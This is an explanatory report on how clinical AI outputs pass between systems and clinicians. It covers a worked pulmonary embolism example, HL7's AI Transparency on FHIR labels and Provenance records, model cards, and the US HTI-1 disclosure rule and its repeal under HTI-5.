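# Transparency of clinical AI outputs to the clinicians and AI systems that use them

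## How an AI output reaches a clinical decision

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help care for patients. It can estimate the risk that a patient will get worse, mark a suspicious spot on a scan, write up a consultation or suggest a drug. An *output* is anything such a system produces for people or other systems to use. Some outputs go straight to a doctor or nurse, while others go into the patient's electronic record, where a second program uses them to produce something else. A *chain* is a sequence of systems and people in which each acts on what the previous one produced, and a *handoff* is the point where an output passes from one to the next. Earlier steps are *upstream* and later ones are *downstream*.

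The user at a handoff often has little besides the output itself. A radiologist who phones a colleague about a scan can say how sure she is and answer questions, which isn't possible when the colleague only reads a line in a record. Transparency in this setting concerns what information must accompany an output so that the next person or program can judge how far to rely on it.

### Kinds of output

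Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, divide clinical AI into predictive AI, which produces probabilities, classes and risk groups, and generative AI, which produces text such as summaries, draft notes, reminders and answers to questions. ONC, the United States government's health technology office, lists readmission risk, early detection of disease and missed appointments as typical targets of predictive AI.

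The most informative form of predictive output is a probability, such as a 62% chance that a scan shows a clot. Many users instead get only a flag, a yes or no produced by comparing the probability with a threshold that someone chose. When users do see a number, it may differ from the one the model computed. Liu and colleagues describe a service at their hospital in Taiwan that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure during dialysis. Its developers set the threshold at 0.355 to balance missed cases against false alarms, then rescaled the display so that this value appears as 0.50. A nurse or program that treats the displayed figure as a probability will therefore misread 0.50 as an even chance.

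An AI finding on an image also shows where the suspected problem is. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dublin hospital where a commercial tool screens chest scans for clots and alerts a trainee radiologist, who sees a coloured map over the suspicious area. The trainee can look at that area and disagree with the tool.

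Generated text is harder to check in this way because it can read just as fluently when the evidence behind it is thin. A proposed order is the form of output closest to action. In February, Oracle (2026), which sells electronic record systems, announced a feature that listens to the conversation at a visit and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, the software also draws on the patient's earlier orders and the physician's habits, and sends the drafts to the physician for approval.

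### Who acts on an output

A consultation note has many users besides the clinicians most people picture. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a signed note may be read by another clinician, copied into a later note or summarised in a referral letter. Orders, billing codes, quality measures, disease registries and other AI tools may also rely on it. If the note gives a wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it.

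Some of the downstream tools are agents, programs in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out through other software. Oracle (2026), which sells agents for notes, orders, billing codes and chart review, described them in August as working together as a system. Elsewhere, agents have so far taken on simpler work. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) reported that the first hospital deployments inside the widely used Epic record system automate administrative tasks.

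Insurers also use clinical outputs, because they decide whether to pay based on what the record contains. NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 US health insurers (2025), and 84% said they used AI or machine learning in some capacity. Among those that sell individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring it for prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Many of that 68% may only have been exploring it.

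### How common chains are

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of AI use in hospitals. It is based on a survey of 2,203 US hospitals from April to October 2025, weighted to represent the whole country. It found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. Predictive AI was used by 69%, and generative AI by 77%, up from 32% a year earlier. Two thirds of hospitals used both kinds.

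The most common use was drafting notes from a recording of the visit, at 73% of hospitals. AI helped interpret medical images at 55% and recommended treatments at 41%. It summarised charts for nursing handovers at 33% and for transfers to another place of care at 26%. It wrote prior authorization requests at 30%, so a request written by one program may well go to another program at the insurer. Hospitals with any AI had an average of 9.4 of the 16 listed uses.

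The survey counted uses but did not record which ones feed each other, so it gives no direct figure for chains of models. An AI-written summary of a chart that contains AI-drafted notes is a chain of two models. If 73% of hospitals have AI-drafted notes and 33% have AI-written summaries for nurses, then between 6% and 33% have both. The true share is probably well towards the top of that range, because the average adopter has more than nine uses.

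The linked systems can also come from different companies. Of the hospitals that use AI on images, 73% got it entirely from suppliers other than the maker of their record system, whereas 67% of hospitals with AI-written discharge summaries got that AI entirely from the maker of their record system. A finding from one company's product can therefore end up in text generated by another's, even if neither company knows how the other's model works.

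### A running example

In this hypothetical case, a patient has a computed tomography (CT) scan of the chest. A detector checks the scan for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of a lung artery, usually by a clot, that can kill quickly. Several programs then handle the result.

| Step | What it received | What it passed on | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | The CT images | A probability of 0.62 | The images |
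| Threshold, set at 0.50 | The number 0.62 | A flag for suspected pulmonary embolism | The number: 0.51 and 0.99 give the same flag |
| Report-drafting model | The flag and the reason for the scan | "Pulmonary embolism" | The word "suspected" |
| Summarising model, months later | The report, among many other notes | "History of pulmonary embolism" | The date, the scan, the part that software played in the report |
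| Ordering agent | The summary | A proposed anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting | The fact that the proposal rests on one line of a summary |

If the detector's probabilities match what doctors later find, about 38 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.62 have no clot. The last step shows none of this uncertainty. An anticoagulant raises the risk of bleeding, and a patient without a clot would take on that risk with no benefit.

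In the table, only the drafting model changed the claim outright, by turning a suspicion into a diagnosis. That goes beyond what makers of such detectors claim for them. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared one of these tools, BriefCase-Triage, for flagging "suspected positive cases". A second FDA clearance, for clots on scans done for other reasons, adds that the preview images in notifications are not for diagnosis. Checking either of the two later steps against its own input would find nothing wrong, because the summary is faithful to the report and an anticoagulant can be a reasonable drug for someone with that history.

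The illustration leaves out the people who would normally review results between the steps. In the Dublin hospital, a trainee immediately opens every flagged scan and classes the finding as true, false or unclear. Unclear findings lead to a dedicated scan of the lung arteries. If someone had done this in the example, there would be much stronger evidence for "pulmonary embolism" than the 0.62. But the words would be the same, so the ordering agent could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the scan.

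A sentence can also be correct and still leave out what the next user needs. Smith and Judeh (2026) illustrate this in *A prebill control plane for record integrity* with a composite case of a 34-year-old woman with a scan-confirmed clot in her lung. Her chart records a long flight before the clot, use of the contraceptive pill, low oxygen and a fast pulse. An AI-compressed note keeps only "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation", which may be all the next clinician sees. The case is invented, like the one above, and Smith works for a company in the documentation business.

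### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

How likely a flagged scan is to show a clot depends on both the detector and the patients. *Sensitivity* is the share of scans with a clot that the detector flags. *Specificity* is the share of scans without a clot that it does not flag. *Prevalence* is the share of all scans that have a clot.

In the example, the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. These figures are realistic, if slightly low. *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (DePry, Parmar et al., 2025) pooled six studies of commercial detectors on dedicated scans of the lung arteries and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 98%, though sensitivity in the individual studies ranged from 80% to 97%.

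Identical flags from the same clot detector are less likely to be right when clots are rarer among the patients scanned. For example, a detector might flag 90% of scans with a clot and wrongly flag 5% of scans without one. In 1,000 scans of patients whose doctors suspect a clot, with a prevalence of 10%, it would flag 90 of the 100 scans with a clot and 45 of the 900 without one, so two in three flags would be right. In 10,000 routine chest scans with a prevalence of 0.6%, it would flag 54 of the 60 scans with a clot and 497 of the 9,940 without one, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

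The prevalence of 0.6% comes from Dublin, where O'Herlihy and colleagues counted clots on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The rate was 0.35% in the four months they studied before the tool was introduced and 0.63% in the same months a year later. The real tool had a far lower false alarm rate than the one in the example, with a specificity of 99.9%, and 21 of its 27 flags were correct. However, its sensitivity was only 65.6%, far below the pooled figure for dedicated scans. Even that may be an overestimate, because the tool was judged against the radiologists' own reports, so clots that both missed were not counted. Over both periods, 77% of the patients with an incidental clot had their treatment changed immediately, mostly by starting or increasing an anticoagulant.

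In the same study, the tool never analysed 21.3% of the eligible scans, in large part because the hospital's software did not route certain types of scan to it. Three of the 35 clots in that period were on those scans, which none of the three measures covers. A scan with no flag could mean that the tool had found nothing or that it had never run, so a program that reads "no flag" as "no clot" would wrongly treat unanalysed scans as clear.

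### Three things called transparency

People who ask for transparent clinical AI may be asking for quite different things.

One is openness about the model in general, such as its purpose, training data, sensitivity and specificity, and the patients it was tested on. Developers put these facts into a model card, which describes the model as a whole and is the same for every patient. In *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh, argues that such disclosures are meant mainly for the hospital purchasers, compliance staff and quality committees who compare and oversee products, rather than for the clinician at the bedside. It is an opinion piece, but the arithmetic above gives it some support. A clinician who knows the detector's accuracy and the prevalence among patients like hers can work out that two flags in three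 are right, but not whether the flag in front of her came from a score of 0.51 or 0.99.

For that, she needs transparency about this particular output, which here would include the 0.62, the threshold, the model version, any missing data and the region of the scan that triggered the alert. Liu and colleagues ask for something close to this when they write that each output must come with the information users need to understand its basis, check it and limit their reliance on it. That information varies with the kind of output. For a risk score, they stress uncertainty and missing inputs, and for generated text, the sources behind each statement and a clear distinction between what the system retrieved and what it composed.

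A separate kind of openness covers the whole chain. It lets a user find out which systems and people handled the information and what each of them changed. Smith and Judeh say a hospital should be able to reconstruct what the AI produced, what the clinician altered and what the person who assigned the billing codes relied on. They want this mainly for audits, which take place after the event, but a downstream user also needs it when acting on the information.

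A hospital can have the first two without the third. In the running example, the detector might have an exemplary model card, and the radiology system might show its score next to the scan, with the threshold and the version. Neither would help the ordering agent, because the phrase "history of pulmonary embolism" doesn't show that it came from a detector. With a record of the chain, the physician who has to approve the order could trace the phrase to a single score of 0.62 and look for a second scan that confirmed or ruled out the embolism.

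## How outputs are transmitted and marked as coming from AI

The ordering agent in the running example can't trace its information back to the detector, partly because of the formats that carried the result. A program can pass on the detector's name and its score of 0.62 only if the message has fields for them, and the next program can use them only if it reads those fields.

### Formats for clinical outputs

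HL7, an international standards organisation, maintains Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that many record systems use to exchange data. A FHIR record consists of units called *resources*. A resource may describe a patient, a single blood pressure reading or a radiology report. Each resource has named elements, so a program can find the date or the result without interpreting prose.

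RiskAssessment is the resource for forecasts, with elements for the predicted outcome, its probability, the data behind the forecast and the person or device that made it. The Taiwanese service that predicts drops in blood pressure during dialysis could use it. A clot detector identifies a current condition, so its finding would more naturally go into an Observation, the general resource for measurements and findings.

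CDS Hooks (clinical decision support hooks) is a standard for showing advice in a patient's electronic record while a clinician works. When the clinician opens a chart or prepares an order, the record system contacts an outside service, which replies with *cards*. A card has a short summary, a level of urgency, the name of its source and sometimes a suggested action that the clinician can accept with a click. Cards have no standard field for a probability, so a developer who wants to show one, such as 0.62, has to write it in the card's text, where other software can't reliably find it.

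Hospitals store and send medical images in a format called DICOM. An AI tool can add its results to the image archive as DICOM objects, such as an outline of a suspicious region or a *structured report*, which holds coded findings, measurements and references to the images. IHE is an organisation that writes rules for using existing standards together. Its AI Results profile specifies which DICOM objects to use for each kind of result, so that one company's viewer can display another company's findings.

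Much of the record is still free text, which has no fields, so the model's name and score appear only if the writer includes them.

The table below shows the general layout of each format. Versions and products differ, and a supplier may leave an optional field empty.

| Format | Model and version | Probability | Inputs used | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR RiskAssessment | Yes, through a link to a device record | Yes | Yes | No separate field |
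| CDS Hooks card | Name of the source, but no version | No | No | No, though the record system can report whether the clinician accepted the advice |
| DICOM structured report, also used in the IHE profile | Yes | Yes, as a coded value in some types of report | Yes, as references to images | Yes, with the time of verification |
| Free text | Only in words | Only in words | Only in words | Usually a signature on the whole document |

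DICOM, the imaging format, can hold the most information of this kind, but in the running example the drafting model turns the detector's flag into text early on. Even if the detector had filled in every DICOM field, those details would have stayed in the image archive.

### The AI label

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* gives all FHIR resources one place to record whether AI had a part in them. Without a common place, a program that receives data from many sources would have to look somewhere different for each kind of output. The document is an implementation guide, a set of additional rules for using FHIR for a particular purpose. It takes no position on where AI is appropriate, as John Moehrke, one of its writers, stressed at an online meeting summarised in *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) by the software company Health Samurai.

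An *AI label* is a machine-readable mark that AI produced or altered a piece of health data. The basic rule is that whenever AI has affected any part of a resource, the system that creates it must add the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") to the resource's meta.security element. Every type of resource has this element in the same position, so a program can check a laboratory result, a care plan and an insurer's decision in the same way, without sending a second request to the server.

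HL7 puts the mark for AI among the security labels, which usually restrict who may see a record, because it reasons that security also covers the integrity of data, including its reliability and origin. There was also a practical reason, since the AIAST code was already a security label. According to Health Samurai, the writers considered FHIR's general-purpose tags but rejected them because programs would then have had to check two places.

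HL7 defines AI as any computer-based logic that handles health data in a way that might affect confidence in the data downstream. Its examples include software that summarises notes, interprets images or identifies medical concepts in text. Under this definition, the detector, the drafting model and the summarising model in the running example would all have to label their outputs.

The label shows that AI was involved, but not which system it was, how much that system contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

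A resource can also mix AI and human contributions. HL7 gives the example of a diagnostic report in which AI supplied only the conclusion and the matching diagnosis code. The system that produces the report labels those two elements AIAST. It also puts AIAST at the top of the resource, along with the code PROCESSINLINE, which signals that there are more labels further down. A downstream program could then ignore the conclusion and still use the rest of the report. HL7's summary of its requirements lists the label at the top as mandatory and labels on single elements as optional.

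### The Provenance record

To learn more than that AI was involved, a user needs *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from. FHIR has a resource for this, also called Provenance, and the guide adds rules for using it with AI. The record links the output to the systems, people and data involved in producing it. Here is how it could look for the detector's finding.

| Element | What it identifies | Entry in the running example |
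|---|---|---|
| Target | The output, or one element of it | The Observation "suspected pulmonary embolism" |
| Occurred | When the AI was used | The time of the analysis |
| Agent | The AI system | A device record with the detector's manufacturer, name and version |
| Agent | A human verifier | The radiologist, if one checked the finding |
| Entity | The model card | The developer's document about the detector |
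| Entity | The prompt, meaning the instructions to the model | None for the detector, but needed for the drafting model |
| Entity | The patient data supplied | The CT scan |

HL7 has used the same pattern on its own work. The change history of one of the guide's code lists, dated September 2025, names the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as author and Moehrke as verifier.

Provenance records let a hospital trace the outputs of a faulty model. If the detector's maker discovers an error in one version, the hospital can search for every Provenance record that names that version as an agent, then open the outputs those records point to. HL7 notes that the outputs found this way may need review but are not necessarily wrong. A similar search can find everything that came from a flawed source document. It can also find outputs from a flawed prompt if the hospital stored the prompt as a separate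 document rather than inside each Provenance record. With labels alone, staff would have to check everything that any AI had produced or changed.

Stored prompts and inputs can contain sensitive patient data, and HL7 advises protecting them accordingly. As a result, a downstream user may be able to see that a prompt exists but not have permission to read it.

Another difficulty is that the Provenance record points to the output, but the output has no pointer back. A program that requests only the detector's Observation will receive the label, which is part of the Observation, but not the Provenance record. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a participant in the project, reports a complaint at a testing event that Provenance is hard to work with. Its author attributes the complaint to unfamiliarity and suggests using the label as a cue to search for the record. A program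 can also ask the server to send the output and the record together, or the producing system can embed the record in the output.

### Missing records and missing labels

Provenance is optional, so HL7 forbids programs from concluding from its absence that no AI was involved. An empty search result means only that the server holds no Provenance details. The drafting model in the running example could label its report correctly, record no Provenance and still follow every rule in the guide. To find out whether AI was involved, a program has to check the label.

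A missing label is better evidence that AI was not used, but only when the data come from a system that follows the guide. HL7 treats the label as a declaration by the system that produces the data and does not specify any way to detect AI. If a clinician pastes text from an outside chatbot into a note, the record system may not label it. The guide also doesn't yet cover HL7 v2 and CDA, older standards for messages and documents, so content that arrives through them has no label under its rules.

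For example, suppose a hospital receives 1,000 notes, AI drafted 500 of them, and 400 of those 500 have the label. Of the 600 unlabelled notes, 100 come from AI, or one in six. A program that treated all 600 as human work would be wrong about those 100. The size of this error depends on how many senders follow the guide, which can't be determined from the notes alone.

### From the ballot text to version 1.0.0

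HL7 decided only recently to make the label mandatory. In the version it put to ballot (formal review and voting) in January 2026, HL7 offered the label and Provenance as two options for implementers. In a later draft, HL7 strongly recommended using both but still did not require the label, reasoning that labels could have adverse effects in some uses. The draft did not name those effects.

At the August 2026 meeting, Moehrke argued that without a label, downstream programs always have to search for Provenance. He had come to favour making the label mandatory, and reported that nearly everyone in the project's online discussion agreed. Version 1.0.0 now includes this requirement.

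| Subject | Ballot text, January 2026 | Version 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the resource | One of two methods to choose from | Required if AI affected any part |
| Meaning of that label | AI influenced the whole resource | AI influenced at least some part |
| AI influence on a single element | Label on the element, with PROCESSINLINE at the top | The same, with AIAST at the top as well |
| Provenance | One of two methods to choose from | Optional addition to the label |
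| Codes for human involvement | Under experiment | Removed |
| Certainty of the AI's inference | No dedicated field | Optional extension |

The change for single elements matters because, under the ballot text, a program that looked for AIAST only at the top of a report could have missed one in which AI wrote only the conclusion. In version 1.0.0, the same check finds that report. The new extension for certainty also allows the detector's 0.62 to be recorded next to the finding.

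Removing the experimental codes made the label simpler but less informative. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* had described a spectrum from data that AI created by itself, to data that AI suggested and a human approved, to data that a human created with some help from AI. Version 1.0.0 gives all of these the same code, and only Provenance can distinguish them.

HL7 does not appear to have officially published version 1.0.0 by mid-November 2026. The text online is a continuous build, a working copy that changes regularly, and HL7 marks it "not an authorized publication". HL7's *Validation Results for AITransparency* (2026), an automatically generated report dated 18 November, includes a request to publish the text as the first edition of a standard for trial use. It shows no current edition and compares the build with the ballot version as its predecessor. Developers can already work from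 the build, but its wording could still change.

### Hard cases for the label

HL7 requires a label on any resource that AI has influenced in any way, so a note drafted by a model keeps its label even if a clinician rewrites nine tenths of it. One example in HL7's guide is an appointment report that has the label even though a clinician is the author and AI only assisted. The next user can't distinguish such a report from an AI draft that a clinician signed without reading. A Provenance record could name both the clinician and the AI system, but it wouldn't show how much of the draft remained unless the hospital had also kept the draft.

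In the same example, an AI system analyses the patient's new laboratory results before the appointment and suggests possible actions. The clinician discusses this analysis with the patient, but the hospital doesn't keep it. Under HL7's approach, the final report's Provenance identifies the AI system and the data it used, so a later user can learn that there was an analysis but not what was in it. If the clinician had then written the report without AI assistance, it would be unclear whether the report needed a label, because AI would have affected its content only through the clinician's judgment.

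Copied text can lose its AI label because the label is attached to the resource rather than to the words. When a clinician copies two sentences from a labelled note into a new one, the clipboard normally carries only the words. Under HL7's rule, the new note should have a label because it contains AI text, but the record system can add one only if it tracks the copying. Even then, the guide's most specific label applies to a whole element, such as a note's text field, so it can't single out the copied sentences. At the August meeting, one participant mentioned a team that links each piece of extracted data to the exact passage it came from. Sam Schifman, another of the guide's writers, replied that such links belong in Provenance, because they would add bulk to the resource that many users don't need.

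A calculation can also hide the AI origin of its inputs. The Wells score, which doctors commonly use to judge how likely a pulmonary embolism is, gives 1.5 points each for a heart rate above 100, recent surgery, and a previous clot in a lung or deep vein, among other items. In the usual two-level version, doctors treat an embolism as likely if the total is above 4. A patient with a fast heart rate and recent surgery has 3 points. If a program also counts the AI-written "history of pulmonary embolism", the total becomes 4.5, and the patient crosses the threshold because of an old finding that perhaps nobody confirmed.

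A calculator that only adds points into a score uses no machine learning, though it arguably falls under the HL7 guide's broad definition of AI. HL7 wrote in the ballot text that simple calculations may not count as AI but that the guide should make them visible too. That sentence is no longer in the overview of version 1.0.0. If one of the inputs is a finding labeled as AI output, HL7's requirements don't specify whether the label passes to the score. Passing it on seems safer, because a score that crosses a threshold only because of that finding can be no more reliable than the finding.

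An output can come from a chain of AI systems. Health Samurai's notes describe a planned voice agent that would fill in a questionnaire from a phone call. Gino Canessa, an engineer at Microsoft, pointed out that this would take three Provenance records, one each for transcribing the call, extracting the answers and completing the form. Moehrke acknowledged that the guide doesn't address such chains, and planned to add a note that they are out of scope for this version. Developers can still record each step separately.

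If an entry is labeled as AI-derived whenever it draws on a labeled entry, the labels accumulate, because so many later entries draw on AI-drafted notes. If 190 of the 200 entries in a patient's record have the label, it no longer helps a clinician decide which entries to check, and she may stop noticing it.

Saturation also affects programs that use the label as a filter. HL7 suggests that drug-recommendation software might need to exclude AI-influenced data, while population-wide queries could often accept it. In the record above, this filter would leave the drug program with ten entries. The program would avoid acting on false AI findings but would also lose the true ones. If the detector's score of 0.62 is accurate, its finding is more likely to be true than false, and a program that ignored it could recommend a drug that is dangerous for someone with that history. The filter would even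 remove findings that a radiologist had confirmed, because AIAST doesn't show whether anyone reviewed them.

Marking individual elements would reduce this loss, since the program could keep the human-written parts of a mixed report. It would still need the Provenance record to separate confirmed findings from unconfirmed ones. As AI contributes to more of the patient record, downstream users depend more on the part of the guide that HL7 has left optional.

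### Uptake

The guide is so new that there is little evidence on its use. At the August meeting, the developer Malte Sussdorff reported that his implementation was running in two German practices with about ten doctors. His software turns dictation into text, replaces details that could identify the patient and uses a language model to suggest entries for the record. Once the doctor approves an entry, the software saves it with a Provenance record. It also saves the transcript as a separate resource, with its own Provenance record and a label for dictation, so that each AI step can be traced.

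Sussdorff said connecting the guide to his product took about an hour with an AI agent, and implementation took another day. At the time he was recording Provenance but not the AI label, and he decided during the meeting to add it. He is also building a display that puts an "AI assisted" mark beside each affected field and opens the Provenance record when the doctor clicks the mark. This is a developer's own account of a small installation, but it suggests the technical work is manageable when one team controls every step. A hospital that buys its detector, record system and drafting model from different companies would need those companies to cooperate.

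Optional marking can spread slowly, as it did with an older kind of tag used for privacy in US health records. These tags mark sensitive information, such as treatment for addiction, so that the recipient can restrict access to it. The US certification programme for health record software let suppliers certify that their products could send and receive documents with these tags. According to the US government's 2025 proposed rule on certification, 35 of 707 certified products were certified for one of these functions and 36 for the other, or about 5% each.

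These figures show that publishing a standard isn't enough to make most suppliers support a function. The AI label is in a similar position, because it is mandatory only for those who choose to follow the guide, and HL7 leaves it to others to decide who must follow it. But the figures can't predict how many suppliers will adopt the label, because privacy tags served another purpose. A system that receives a privacy tag has to control who sees the document, which is more work than displaying a mark that AI was involved. The figures also count what products were certified to do, not how often hospitals used the tags.

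## Documentation of the model and whether anyone uses it

HL7's Provenance record can include a link to the model card. The link helps only if the developer has written a card and the next user opens it. In the United States, a federal rule has required developers of health record software to supply this kind of information since the start of 2025. The government is ending that requirement in December 2026, partly because, it says, few clinicians looked at the information.

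### What a user can learn from a model card

A model card describes the model as a whole. For the clot detector in the running example, it might contain these entries.

| Part of the card | Possible entry | Use to someone downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags suspected pulmonary embolism so that a radiologist reads the scan sooner | A report-drafting model should not treat the flag as a diagnosis |
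| Population | Adults scanned because a doctor suspected a clot | The tested figures may not hold for a 15-year-old or a routine scan |
| Training data | 40,000 scans from four hospitals, all with the same make of scanner | A hospital with another make has a reason to test the tool first |
| Tested performance | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%, at a threshold of 0.50 | A hospital that knows its own prevalence can work out how many flags will be right |
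| Known limits | Does not analyse scans with thick slices | A missing flag on such a scan is not a negative result |

Because the card is the same for every patient, it can't show whether a particular output is right.

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the tool works badly. Suppose the developer tested the detector on 1,000 scans with a clot, and it flagged 900. It might have flagged 846 of the 900 scans from newer scanners (94%) but only 54 of the 100 from older ones. The card's figure of 90% would be correct, but at a hospital with older scanners the detector would miss almost half of the clots. A better card would give separate results for each type of scanner.

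Test results also do not guarantee the same performance elsewhere. The Dublin hospital's tool did far worse on routine scans than commercial detectors do on dedicated scans of the lung arteries.

### From the Model Facts label to the applied model card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards for machine learning in general in 2019. A year later, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University adapted the idea for medicine with the Model Facts label, a one-page summary that resembles a drug label. Their example described Duke's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It listed the model's inputs, intended patients and test results, followed by directions for use and warnings about when not to use the model. Sendak's team wrote the label for the clinicians who would act on the model's scores.

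The applied model card is a longer template that developers fill in. The Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, designed it with the federal disclosure rules in mind, so that developers could use the same material for both. The card is voluntary and is more useful to someone choosing a product than to someone responding to an alert.

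### The 31 source attributes

ONC runs a certification programme for health record software. According to the National Law Review, developers don't have to take part, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024. ONC can therefore affect almost every hospital in the country without regulating hospitals directly.

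In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule known as HTI-1, short for Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability, which brought predictive AI into the programme. Under HTI-1, software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, had to let users see 31 *source attributes*. These are items of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a personal blog about health care and AI, summarises what they cover:

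- who built the tool and who paid for it
- what it is for and which patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

ONC called these the "AI model card" requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). HTI-1 also required developers to analyse what could go wrong with their predictive tools and take steps to prevent it.

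In the announcement that Health IT Answers reposted as *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, HHS described a consistent set of basic information that clinical users could use to assess whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The choice of clinical users as the audience became important when ONC later judged whether the rule had worked.

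### The repeal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2024 | ONC publishes HTI-1 |
| 1 January 2025 | The 31 source attributes must be available to users |
| 29 December 2025 | The government proposes to remove them, in the HTI-5 rule |
| 27 February 2026 | The period for public comment ends |
| 28 October 2026 | ONC publishes the final HTI-5 rule |
| 28 December 2026 | The requirement ends |

The proposal, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), came three days before the attributes had been mandatory for a year. It would broadly deregulate health record software, and the model cards were one of many items. ONC wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited two reasons for its proposal on model cards, a lack of demonstrated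 clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

The government received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC then scaled back much of the proposal but still removed the model cards. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34. For example, ONC kept the privacy and security criteria and postponed changes to older document formats that rural hospitals still rely on.

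The final rule removes the requirements to support source attributes, to let users view and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. It also removes the source attributes for alerts that follow rules written by people, such as a reminder based on a clinical guideline, but users of those alerts still have a function for sending feedback. The rule also removes from the programme the privacy tags that few suppliers had certified.

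According to the National Law Review, ONC points out that developers can keep a function in their products after its criterion is removed. ONC reasons that functions such as family health history are so widespread that the market will preserve them. This reasoning is much weaker for model cards. A developer can leave the 31 fields in place at no cost, but has to spend money to keep them accurate each time the model changes, and ONC's own case for repeal is that customers rarely look at them.

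### The argument for mandatory disclosure

The case for a rule like HTI-1 rests on four premises:

- Hospitals and clinicians lack information they need to judge a tool.
- A disclosure rule gets this information to them.
- They use it once they have it.
- Using it leads to better decisions about which tools to buy and when to rely on them.

ONC mainly disputed the premise that people use the information. The other premises also need checking, because the argument fails if any premise is false.

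### What hospitals can find out without the rule

The FDA reviews clot detectors and many other imaging tools as medical devices, and their makers must supply *labelling*, which includes the instructions for use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that labelling for AI-enabled devices explain that the device uses AI, what the model takes in and produces, how the maker developed and tested it, and what its limits are. The FDA suggested a model card as one way to present this information and included an example. Makers can choose another approach because FDA guidance is a recommendation.

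People who haven't bought a device often have only the summary the FDA publishes after reviewing it. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 items covering how the maker built and tested the model. The average score was 3.3. More than half the summaries gave no performance figure. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after 2021, when the FDA issued principles for good practice in machine learning.

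Hospitals that use the devices may be better informed than these scores suggest, because the instructions for use may contain more than the summary. But a hospital would have trouble using the summaries to compare products before buying one, and a doctor would have trouble using them to assess a finding from a device that her own hospital doesn't own.

Predictive tools inside the record system may not even have a summary. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of them fall outside FDA device review. A hospital that wants to know which patients a readmission score was tested on would have to ask the developer. The premise that hospitals lack information is the best supported of the four.

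### How far the disclosures reached

HTI-1 required developers of certified record software to disclose the attributes of tools supplied as part of that software. The requirement did not cover a clot detector that a radiology department bought from another company. Richwine and colleagues found that most hospitals with AI for images get all of it from such companies. The record software had to let hospitals enter attributes for these tools, but the tools' makers did not have to provide them.

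Even for tools that HTI-1 covered, the software could mark some entries as unavailable, such as the results of validation on outside data if nobody had done any. Such an entry is still useful to a purchasing committee, which learns that no one has tested the tool outside the data its developer used, but a clinician responding to an alert can do much less with it.

The attributes also stayed inside the software of the hospital that used the tool. If a doctor there quoted a risk score in a referral letter, the specialist who received it got the score without the attributes. Under HTI-1, a tool's direct users could see the attributes, but when an output is passed along a chain, most of its users are further downstream.

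### Whether anyone opened the cards

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, ONC gave three reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first claim came from developers, who reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to the National Law Review.

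This is a stronger claim than the one in the proposal. ONC said in December 2025 that clinical utility had not been demonstrated, meaning that evidence was lacking after less than a year. Research on hospital software usually takes longer than that to plan, carry out and publish. Suppose that if hospitals were routinely using the cards, there would be a 20% chance of a published study showing it within the first year. The chance of there being no such study would then be 80% if hospitals routinely used the cards and close to 100% if they didn't. The lack of a study should therefore lower a 50% estimate of the probability of routine use only to about 44%.

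The developers' reports count as evidence because their software can record each time a user opens a card. However, developers also bear the cost of the requirement. If ONC asks for public evidence that anyone opens a source attribute, the companies best placed to publish it benefit if there is none. Counts of openings by user role would have been much more informative than a general statement that most clinicians didn't engage.

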